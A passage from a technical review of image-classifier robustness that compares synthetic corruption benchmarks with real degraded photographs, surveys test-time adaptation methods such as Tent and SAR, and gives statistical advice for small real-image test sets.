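| Very strong noise | 70.0 | 60.0 | 56.2 | +3.8 | −3.5 |
| Well-chosen noise | 76.0 | 67.0 | 63.5 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

Longer training raises accuracy on the shifted images, but only as much as expected from the model's accuracy on unshifted images. Training with very strong noise makes the drop in accuracy between the two test sets smaller than expected, but the model is still less accurate than the ordinary model on both. Only the well-chosen noise improves both accuracy on the shifted images and accuracy relative to what is expected, as Taori and colleagues require of a useful intervention.

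The strong-noise case has a counterpart in real video. One of their tests scores each model on the frame it classifies worst in each short stretch of video. On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 networks among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

### 204 models on new photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some robustness intervention, such as augmentation, adversarial training or a changed architecture, in 213 test conditions. The most important natural test was ImageNetV2. Some of the same researchers had built it earlier by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure to get new photographs of the same classes.

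Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and the interventions hardly changed how far models were from that prediction. Among the models without standard training, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, averaged over many types, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Several models improved a lot on the corruptions without improving at all on ImageNetV2's new photographs.

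Training on much larger datasets was the main exception, but its benefit was small and unreliable. The best such models were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, while a network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Synthetic tests therefore had little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict.

Accuracy under a few individual corruptions, such as brightness changes or Gaussian blur, was more closely related to accuracy on the new datasets than average accuracy across all corruptions was. But models trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on the new datasets, so a corruption can be useful for testing models but not for training them.

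### Renditions, blurry photographs and shop fronts

Hendrycks and colleagues argued the opposite in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced DeepAugment. They collected four new datasets, two of which test ordinary ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, toys and origami. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs, which they found by searching Flickr for a class name and the word "blurry".

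The table gives ResNet-50 error rates in percent. The middle column averages four synthetic blurs from ImageNet-C.

| Training | Renditions | Synthetic blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
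| Adversarial training | 68.6 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labelled images | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |

Every augmentation that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur, and adversarial training made both worse. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a sound stand-in for real corruptions. For blur, the ranking of methods supports this conclusion, but the size of the gains does not, because DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by only 7 on real blur. A larger network, ResNet-152, had an error rate of 54.3% on the real photographs with no special augmentation, about the same as AugMix or DeepAugment alone.

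Noise augmentation reduced errors the least. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of about three points either way, so the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise could be chance. The 7-point gain from the combined method is too large to be chance. Better general accuracy doesn't explain it, since that network is slightly worse than the ordinary one on clean ImageNet photographs.

The other two datasets have their own training sets. In StreetView StoreFronts, a network sorts shop fronts into 20 types of business. Its training images came from a new camera system in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Each shifted test set has 10,000 images and changes only one condition. The table again gives error rates.

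| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | Images from 2017 | Images from France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

AugMix helped by about a point, but the other augmentations did harm. The older camera raised the ordinary network's error by only 1.4 points, so the augmentations had almost no loss to recover. Error doubled on French shop fronts, but these differ from Mexican ones in architecture and design, and a network can't learn those differences from Mexican images with added noise.

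The last dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, changes the size, viewpoint, zoom and visibility of clothes in photographs. AugMix raised the average precision score on the shifted images from 55.1 to 57.3, and speckle noise raised it to 55.8. Both also raised the score on unshifted images, by 2.8 and 1.3 points, so the networks had improved at the task in general.

### What the two studies measured

The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their data. In an appendix, Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix on the renditions and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. This is consistent with the 10.7-point fall in error that Hendrycks and colleagues report, and it means augmentation can help with some natural shifts.

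Neither ImageNetV2 nor the renditions can show whether noise training helps with real noise. ImageNetV2 is a new sample of ordinary photographs, with no more grain or blur than the original. Accuracy on it is 11 to 14 points lower than on ImageNet, but part of that drop may come from how its makers selected the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for selection biases and put the drop at 3.6 points. The renditions, such as a painting of a lighthouse, are not degraded photographs either. Among the main tests in both papers, the blurry photographs come closest to testing the effect on real degradation, but they cover only one kind.

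Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance measures how closely augmentations resemble a corruption, and they suggest that this kind of resemblance explains the conflict. Robustness to a synthetic corruption should carry over to a real one if the two change a network's features in similar ways, but probably not otherwise. The two papers used different real and synthetic data, so their synthetic corruptions may have resembled the real ones to different degrees. The results above fit this explanation well. DeepAugment distorts texture and helps with renditions, which have unusual textures, while AugMix helps with blur because it overlays shifted copies of an image.

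But Mintun and colleagues offered this as a possible mechanism and did no experiments on real corruptions. Measuring the resemblance for real degradation would require matched pairs of clean and degraded photographs.

### A camera in a dark room

ImageNet-ES, from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024), pairs each photograph with a known original, so the content and label stay the same while the capture changes. The researchers displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one about 100 times on average. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied three camera settings. A high ISO adds noise, a wide aperture narrows the range of distances in focus, and the shutter speed changes the exposure.

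They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with different augmentations on the originals from the validation half and tested it on photographs of the other 1,000 pictures. In some runs they replaced half of the training images with real captures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning images | Clean originals | ImageNet-C | Real captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
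| Simple colour changes added | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment added | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half replaced by real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half real captures, plus all the augmentations | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on synthetic corruptions by about six points but didn't help on real captures, where accuracy fell by half a point, too little to count as harm. Training on real captures raised accuracy by six points on other real captures and by less than one on ImageNet-C. Adding all the augmentations to the real captures lowered accuracy on the real test by two points. A developer who tuned on ImageNet-C would therefore have chosen the augmentations, even though training on real captures worked better on real degradation.

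The comparison favors the real captures, which came from the same camera, screen and room as the test. It also puts the augmentations at a disadvantage, because they were used only in a short fine-tuning on about 1,000 pictures. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, using the same two methods throughout full training cut the error on ImageNet-C by 17 points.

In the same paper, however, a ResNet-50 fully trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% on the photographs with manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the paper lists the augmented network as pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so the 11-point gain can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

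The successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has the same problem. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, producing 192,000 images. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) points out that prints show the effect of room lighting more realistically than a screen, which gives off its own light. The table compares the two networks on both datasets.

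| Network | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, average manual setting | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, average manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| With DeepAugment, AugMix and larger pretraining | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |

The gains are large everywhere, but these figures don't show how much comes from augmentation and how much from pretraining. Testing an ordinary ResNet-50 with the larger pretraining would have separated the two. Even the better network misclassifies nearly two thirds of the prints under automatic exposure, although it scores 87% on the originals.

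Baek and colleagues next adjusted the camera instead of the network. Their method, Lens, takes several shots of a scene at different settings and keeps the one for which the network assigns its top answer the highest probability. With 27 shots to choose from, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 43.3% on the prints, more than the augmented one did with automatic exposure. The augmented network with Lens reached 65.1%. Capturing all 27 shots takes 2.4 seconds and requires a still scene. On two small networks, a version using only the 18 fastest settings took 0.16 seconds and kept part of the gain on prints. For a fixed inspection camera, retaking a bad picture may help more than any training noise.

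### Photographs taken by blind people

Laboratory captures vary only the factors that the researchers chose. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) uses photographs with naturally occurring flaws. Blind people took the photographs to learn what was in front of them, and could not check the results. The dataset has 8,900 photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Three workers labelled each one, and a prediction counts as correct if it names any object that at least two of them saw.

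Earlier annotations list the flaws in most of the pictures, but don't include sensor noise. In this set, 3,755 have bad framing, 2,528 are blurred and 1,112 need rotating. Far fewer are too bright (320), too dark (287) or partly covered by something such as a finger (169).

Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 published models. The table shows the accuracy of several ResNet-50 networks. The column for loss from flaws is calculated from the two columns before it.

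| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Photographs without flaws | Photographs with flaws | Loss from flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 | 10.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 34.1 | 10.4 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 74.6 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 32.5 | 10.2 |
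| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 10.4 |

Of these networks, the one with the best ImageNet-C score beat ordinary training by 17 points on that benchmark but did three points worse than ordinary training on the flawed photographs. Across the whole collection, the 60 models with robustness interventions had an average effective robustness of only 0.04 points from unflawed to flawed photographs.

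*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* suggests that these models are over-optimised for the synthetic corruptions, but the last column of the table makes a different explanation more likely. Augmentation barely changed the accuracy lost to flaws, which stayed between 10 and 11 points. Accuracy fell on this kind of photograph in general, with or without flaws. The pictures mostly show household objects at close range, and the augmented networks seem to have been slightly worse at recognising those.

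The evidence on noise also has gaps. Bad framing and rotation are common in these photographs, and no one trains with Gaussian noise to fix them. The noise-trained network is also a poor representative of noise training, since it scored only 40.5% on ImageNet-C, while the best Gaussian-trained network of Rusak and colleagues reached 49.4%. Finally, the division into flawed and unflawed photographs is loose. The two groups and the 1,753 unlabelled pictures add up to 10,895, about 2,000 more than the dataset contains, so many photographs must count as both.

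### Fog, snow and night on the road

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in good conditions. They scored each network on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which has real pictures of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the correlations between these scores across networks.

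| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Networks rank in much the same order on synthetic snow as on real snow, even though the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog predicts the ranking in real fog poorly, and pictures of frost pasted over the scene predict performance in real fog better. The benchmark's brightness program predicts performance at night poorly, as expected, because it makes pictures lighter.

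The overall correlation is not enough to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions can reliably replace collecting pictures in bad weather. They correlated raw scores, and a network that is better in general will score higher on both sets. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to remove this effect, but nobody has applied it here. Agnihotri and colleagues also compared existing networks and didn't train any with and without augmentation. Their results help a developer decide which synthetic tests to trust when choosing a network for snow or fog, but don't show whether training on synthetic weather would improve one.

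### Building a small test set of real images

Because published results are so mixed, a developer needs to test on real pictures from the place where the model will be used. A few hundred can be enough to detect a useful gain if they are a representative sample and the developer tests both models on the same ones.

The simplest fair sample is a random draw from the images the system receives, spread over its cameras, sites and times of day. If severe degradation is rare, the developer can draw extra pictures from dark hours or bad weather and report those results separately. It is a mistake to collect pictures that an existing model got wrong, because such a set mainly measures how much a model differs from the one used to choose them. On ImageNet-A, a benchmark made from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score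 near chance, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

People should label the flaws in each picture as well as the object. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) provides a workable list: blur, too bright, too dark, obstruction, bad framing and wrong rotation. The list doesn't include sensor noise, so a developer interested in it has to add it. The scheme also records whether a person can recognise the content, and it is best to decide what to do with unrecognisable pictures before looking at any model's answers. Because a picture can have several flaws at once, *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) codes each flaw as present or absent and uses a statistical model to estimate its separate effect.

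Tests on real degradation need a physical measure of severity, such as exposure time, ISO or light level. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies with real cameras often lack shared conventions for severity, which makes their results hard to compare.

Where possible, each degraded picture should be paired with a clean picture of the same object, taken from the same position in good light and at a low ISO. The clean picture provides a reliable label and shows whether the model can recognise the object without the degradation. It also helps separate tolerance of degradation from general improvement. If noise training raises accuracy from 60% to 65% on the degraded pictures and from 80% to 82% on the clean ones, two of the five points probably reflect general improvement, and the other three are specific to degradation.

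For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 pictures and an accuracy of 60%, the approximate 95% confidence interval extends 4.8 points either way. For small sets, or accuracies near 0% or 100%, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval that Taori and colleagues use is safer, and standard statistics software computes it.

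Comparing two models on the same pictures is more precise, because pictures that both get right or both get wrong tell nothing about the difference. Let $b$ be the number of pictures that only the noise-trained model gets right and $c$ the number that only the control gets right. The estimated gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a margin of about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $n=400$, $b=40$ and $c=20$, the gain is 5 points with a margin of 3.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the developer had tested each model on a separate set of 400 pictures, the margin would have been 6.7 points, and the same gain could have been due to chance. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so at the same 15% rate of disagreement, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,440 pictures.

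These formulas are valid only for independent pictures, and repeated shots of one object are not independent. Twenty shots of each of 20 products are closer to a sample of 20 than to one of 400. The 54,000 ImageNet-ES test photographs taken with manual settings show only 1,000 original images. The developer should average the results over all the shots of each object, then calculate the margin from the variation between objects.

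## Large-scale pretraining and adaptation during use

A developer who cannot predict the degradation well enough to design augmentation for it can start from a model pretrained on a very large collection of web images, many of which are noisy, blurred or compressed. Alternatively, the developer can let the model adapt during use to whatever degradation appears.

### Exposure and generalisation

ImageNet-C measures tolerance of unseen corruptions only if the training images don't contain them. ImageNet roughly meets this condition, but web-scale datasets don't. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling its noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Pretraining on such a collection is in effect noise augmentation, although nobody selected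 the noise. The resulting ImageNet-C score may therefore belong on the diagonal of a cross-test table, where training and test corruptions match.

The gain from pretraining can be large. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) reported that a ResNeXt-101 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 66.6% when trained on ImageNet alone and 51.7% when first pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. By contrast, on the undegraded photographs of ImageNetV2, larger training sets gave at most about two points of effective robustness in 2020.

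Either exposure to corrupted pictures or better features in general would explain the gain. The cleanest way to separate the two would be to pretrain the same model with and without the corrupted pictures. This is very expensive, so Li and colleagues instead looked for corruptions that the web is unlikely to contain.

### Six new distortions

LAION-C, published in June 2025, applies six synthetic distortions at five severities:

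- **Mosaic** divides the image into a grid and replaces each tile with a different picture of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the image sideways, offsets the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
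- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.

Li and colleagues started with a larger pool of distortions that disturb texture, colour or edges. Current models performed well on the simpler ones, so the researchers kept distortions that were unlikely to appear even in web-scale data and that tested abilities relevant to recognising objects. They set the strongest severity so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer scored at chance.

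Li and colleagues also checked how unfamiliar LAION-C was. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models also scored lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Neither result is conclusive, because stronger distortions also increase this distance and lower accuracy. Mintun and colleagues had matched their new benchmark's difficulty to ImageNet-C's for this reason, but Li and colleagues did not.

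Li and colleagues ran 58 models on the test, which has more than 130,000 images in 16 everyday classes. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a subset of 48,000 images. Nineteen students provided the human scores in 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They then had two seconds to choose a class.

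The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. Chance is 6.25%. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest overall score. The ResNet-50 was trained with a modern recipe.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
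| Glitched | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. In 2018, people were far ahead of networks on distortions that the networks had not trained on. EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, which leave parts of the picture intact or change only their brightness. The best person beat it on the first three, although a related model, EVA02, scored 58.2% on vertical lines and 78.2% on glitched images. The comparison slightly favours the models because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of roughly six people per distortion, but this can't explain gaps of 34 points on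 the checkerboard and 41 on geometric shapes.

The benchmark therefore shows that strong pretrained models do more than recognise corruptions from their training data. But some of the six distortions may not be entirely new to them. Li and colleagues suggest that models cope with covered objects because of masked image modelling, a form of pretraining, used for the EVA models, that teaches a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. If so, the stickers and shapes resemble part of the training task. The models also seem to use the background, since some still find the right class at the strongest setting, where stickers cover about 92% of the object.

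The result also does not show that the amount of web data is what matters. Two vision transformers of similar size had almost the same accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures (85.5% and 85.4%), but the one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%. The LAION-pretrained model divides images into coarser patches, which may explain some of the difference.

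Training on a known corruption still greatly improves accuracy on it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large LAION-pretrained models on 336,000 images with the six distortions, and its average accuracy on them rose from 57% to 88%. They did this to show that the distorted images contain enough information to classify, but the gain also shows that general robustness is still far less effective than training on the specific distortions.

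ImageNet-C rankings are still somewhat informative. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66. A developer can use ImageNet-C as a first filter for pretrained models, but not as the final test. The LAION-C distortions are all synthetic and deliberately unnatural, so a high LAION-C score is no evidence of how well a model handles dim images or a dirty camera.

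### Corruptions that still hurt vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, "presumably" because their training data contain so many. They therefore tested noise, blur and snow, which affect these models more. These corruptions lowered average accuracy on an object-recognition task from 94.1% to 87.3% for LLaVA-NEXT, an open model released in 2024. The researchers did not test whether the training data explain the models' robustness.

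A much broader test appeared in March 2026. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings to two sets of questions. Their main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion weights. Some questions are answerable without the picture, so they divide the loss of accuracy by the benefit of having the picture at all:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}}}$$

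$A$ is accuracy, and RCE stands for relative corruption error. An RCE of 100% means that the model does no better with the corrupted picture than with none. For example, Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% on MMBench, whose questions mostly depend on the picture, and 40.0% without pictures. The most damaging corruption lowered its accuracy by 33.9 points, which is 70% of the 48.4 points that the pictures had added.

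The table shows the most harmful corruptions, averaged over the models. MMMU-Pro is a set of university-level questions that depend less on the picture.

| Corruption | Setting | RCE on MMBench (%) | RCE on MMMU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | strong | 66 | 73 |
| Elastic stretching | strong | 54 | 73 |
| Upsampling | medium | 34 | 58 |
| Zoom blur | strong | 25 | 78 |
| Glass blur | mild | 17 (calculated) | 45 |

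Upsampling changes an image's resolution and leaves interpolation artefacts. Mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models' image networks, which cut a picture into patches, depend on the fine spatial arrangement within each patch. Noise augmentation does not address this weakness directly. Strong shot noise also lowered scores, by 12.9 points for the Gemma model and 5.1 for the Qwen models.

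Mild glass blur hurt performance more than strong glass blur in this benchmark, so the severity labels evidently don't measure difficulty for a model, and comparing "mild" blur with "strong" darkening means little. Some alterations also fall outside the definition of a corruption. Flipping pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, but these changes can alter the correct answer to a question about position or colour.

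In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) studied small models for phones and other devices. Gaussian blur lowered accuracy by three points in both a 500-million-weight model and a 7-billion-weight model compressed to four bits per weight. Compression seemed to account for the three-point drop in the larger model. The test used only 100 images, so each drop amounts to three images. Erol chose images that both models had answered correctly before blurring, so the scores could only fall.

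All three studies used synthetic corruptions only, and their models are much smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026.

### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, with unlabelled inputs. The simplest version works on the batch-normalisation layers found in many convolutional networks. For each feature channel, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learned in training:

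$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training images. Fog or noise changes the typical size and spread of the signals, so these values no longer fit and later layers receive inputs on the wrong scale. Schneider and colleagues replace them with a blend of the training statistics ($s$) and the statistics of $n$ images from use ($t$):

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

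Here $w$ is the share of the blend that comes from the new images. The training statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. With $N=0$ they have no effect, and with a very large $N$ the network does not adapt. Schneider and colleagues suggest a value between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

Suppose a channel's responses had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and fog changes these to 16 and 2. On a foggy picture, an average response is 16, and a response one standard deviation above average is 18. With $N=16$ and $n=32$, $w$ is 2/3. The blended mean is $10/3+2\times16/3=14$, and the blended variance is $16/3+2\times4/3=8$. The table shows the two responses after normalisation but before the scale and shift.

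| Statistics used | Mean | Standard deviation | Average response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Blend | 14 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Foggy images only | 16 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Normalizing with the training statistics gives the next layer an unusually high value even for an average response to the foggy images. Normalizing with the foggy images' own statistics restores the values of 0 and 1 that the same responses would have on clean pictures.

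The table below gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C, in percent. Full adaptation used thousands of images with the same corruption at the same severity.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 50.4 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

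Adaptation raised the ordinary network to 50.7% without retraining, slightly above the 49.4% that Rusak and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning with Gaussian noise. It also helped the augmented networks, so the two approaches can be combined, although the most robust network gained least. Adapting with 32 to 64 images was enough for most of the benefit. Even one image lowered the ordinary network's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4% when the blend gave enough weight to the training statistics. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports that updating the statistics makes networks more robust.

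Schneider and colleagues infer that the features a network needs are often still present in a corrupted image, but on the wrong scale. Large-scale pretraining seems to fix much the same problem. Adaptation lowered the mCE of the ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-101 by 9.9 points, but it lowered that of the copy pretrained on Instagram pictures by only 0.1 points, and it raised that of a larger pretrained network by 1.6 points. The gains from pretraining and adaptation therefore can't be expected to add together.

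The same statistics can also be used to detect a drop in accuracy. Schneider and colleagues measured how far the statistics had moved from their training values and found that the distance predicted the error rate. When they had fitted the relation on the same corruption, the prediction was typically within one or two points. For a different corruption in the same family, it was off by 5 to 15 points. Such predictions are too rough to replace labelled tests, but they are good enough to flag a camera that has gone out of focus.

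### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and train the network during use. Without labels they can't compute the usual loss, so they minimise the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. Entropy is high when the network is unsure and zero when it puts all the probability on one class. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because confident predictions are more often correct and because stronger corruption raises entropy. For each batch, Tent does the following:

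1. It normalises the signals with the batch's own statistics and makes its predictions.
2. It computes the average entropy of those predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy, changing only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights.
4. It uses the changed network for the next batch.

The method needs a batch because, with a single picture, it can reach a useless solution by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Sharing the same scales and shifts across many pictures makes this harder.

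On ImageNet-C, Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the normalisation statistics alone and 50.2% for adversarial noise training without adaptation. Adversarial noise training still did better on the noise corruptions, which it targets. Adaptation also helps more when corruption is more severe. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Tent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 86.9% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the strongest.

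However, training on confidence can reinforce mistakes, because confident predictions can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Small batches, mixed corruptions and shifting classes

Most of these results come from an easy setting, in which data arrives in large batches with one corruption at one severity and the classes in random order. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes three common situations in which adaptation may do nothing or cause harm.

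With small batches, chance differences between images distort the new statistics. Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to beat the unadapted network when they used the new statistics alone.

When corruptions are mixed, the average statistics fit none of the images. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities together, re-estimating the statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The same problem arises on a server that receives photographs from thousands of different phones.

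When the mix of classes shifts, normalisation removes information that the network needs. In the fog example, suppose a channel responds to fur and every picture in the batch shows a dog. All the responses are then close to 18, so the new mean is also about 18, and normalisation reduces the evidence for a dog to nearly zero. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) reports that DeYO, a later adaptation method, fell below 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C when the mix of classes shifted strongly over time.

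Layer and group normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so they don't depend on the rest of the batch. Niu and colleagues found that networks with these layers adapt more stably. But entropy minimisation could still make such a network collapse, assigning every image to the same class. A network that does this with full confidence has zero entropy, so collapse satisfies the objective perfectly. Collapse happened under severe Gaussian noise, after a few images had produced very large updates.

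Their method, SAR, skips pictures with high entropy and looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the entropy. It restores the original scales and shifts if the average entropy falls too low. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) adapted to one picture at a time. Their method fixes a target for each class in the network's feature space before use begins, stores one picture per predicted class, and resets the model if it starts to classify the stored pictures alike. It had the best average accuracy at batch size one in all 16 combinations of network, protocol and stream order that they tried, again on synthetic corruptions.

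### The cost of adapting on time

Adaptation takes time, and late answers may be useless. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the strongest severity, with batches of 64 pictures. The fourth column of the table counts skipped pictures as errors, in a stream that arrives about as fast as the unadapted network can process it. The last column shows accuracy after adaptation has used up one extra second and stopped.

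| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Accuracy without a time limit | Accuracy in a full-speed stream | Accuracy after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 | 18.2 | 18.2 | – |
| New statistics only | 41 | 31.7 | 30.8 | did not run out |
| Tent | 97 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| SHOT-IM | 121 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 32.2 |
| SAR | 195 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

Tent worked better than computing new statistics when time didn't matter, but in the full-speed stream it processed only 41% of the batches and did worse than no adaptation. Computing new statistics took almost no extra time and kept nearly all its benefit in the stream, though it lowered accuracy on defocus blur from 17.9% to 15.1%.

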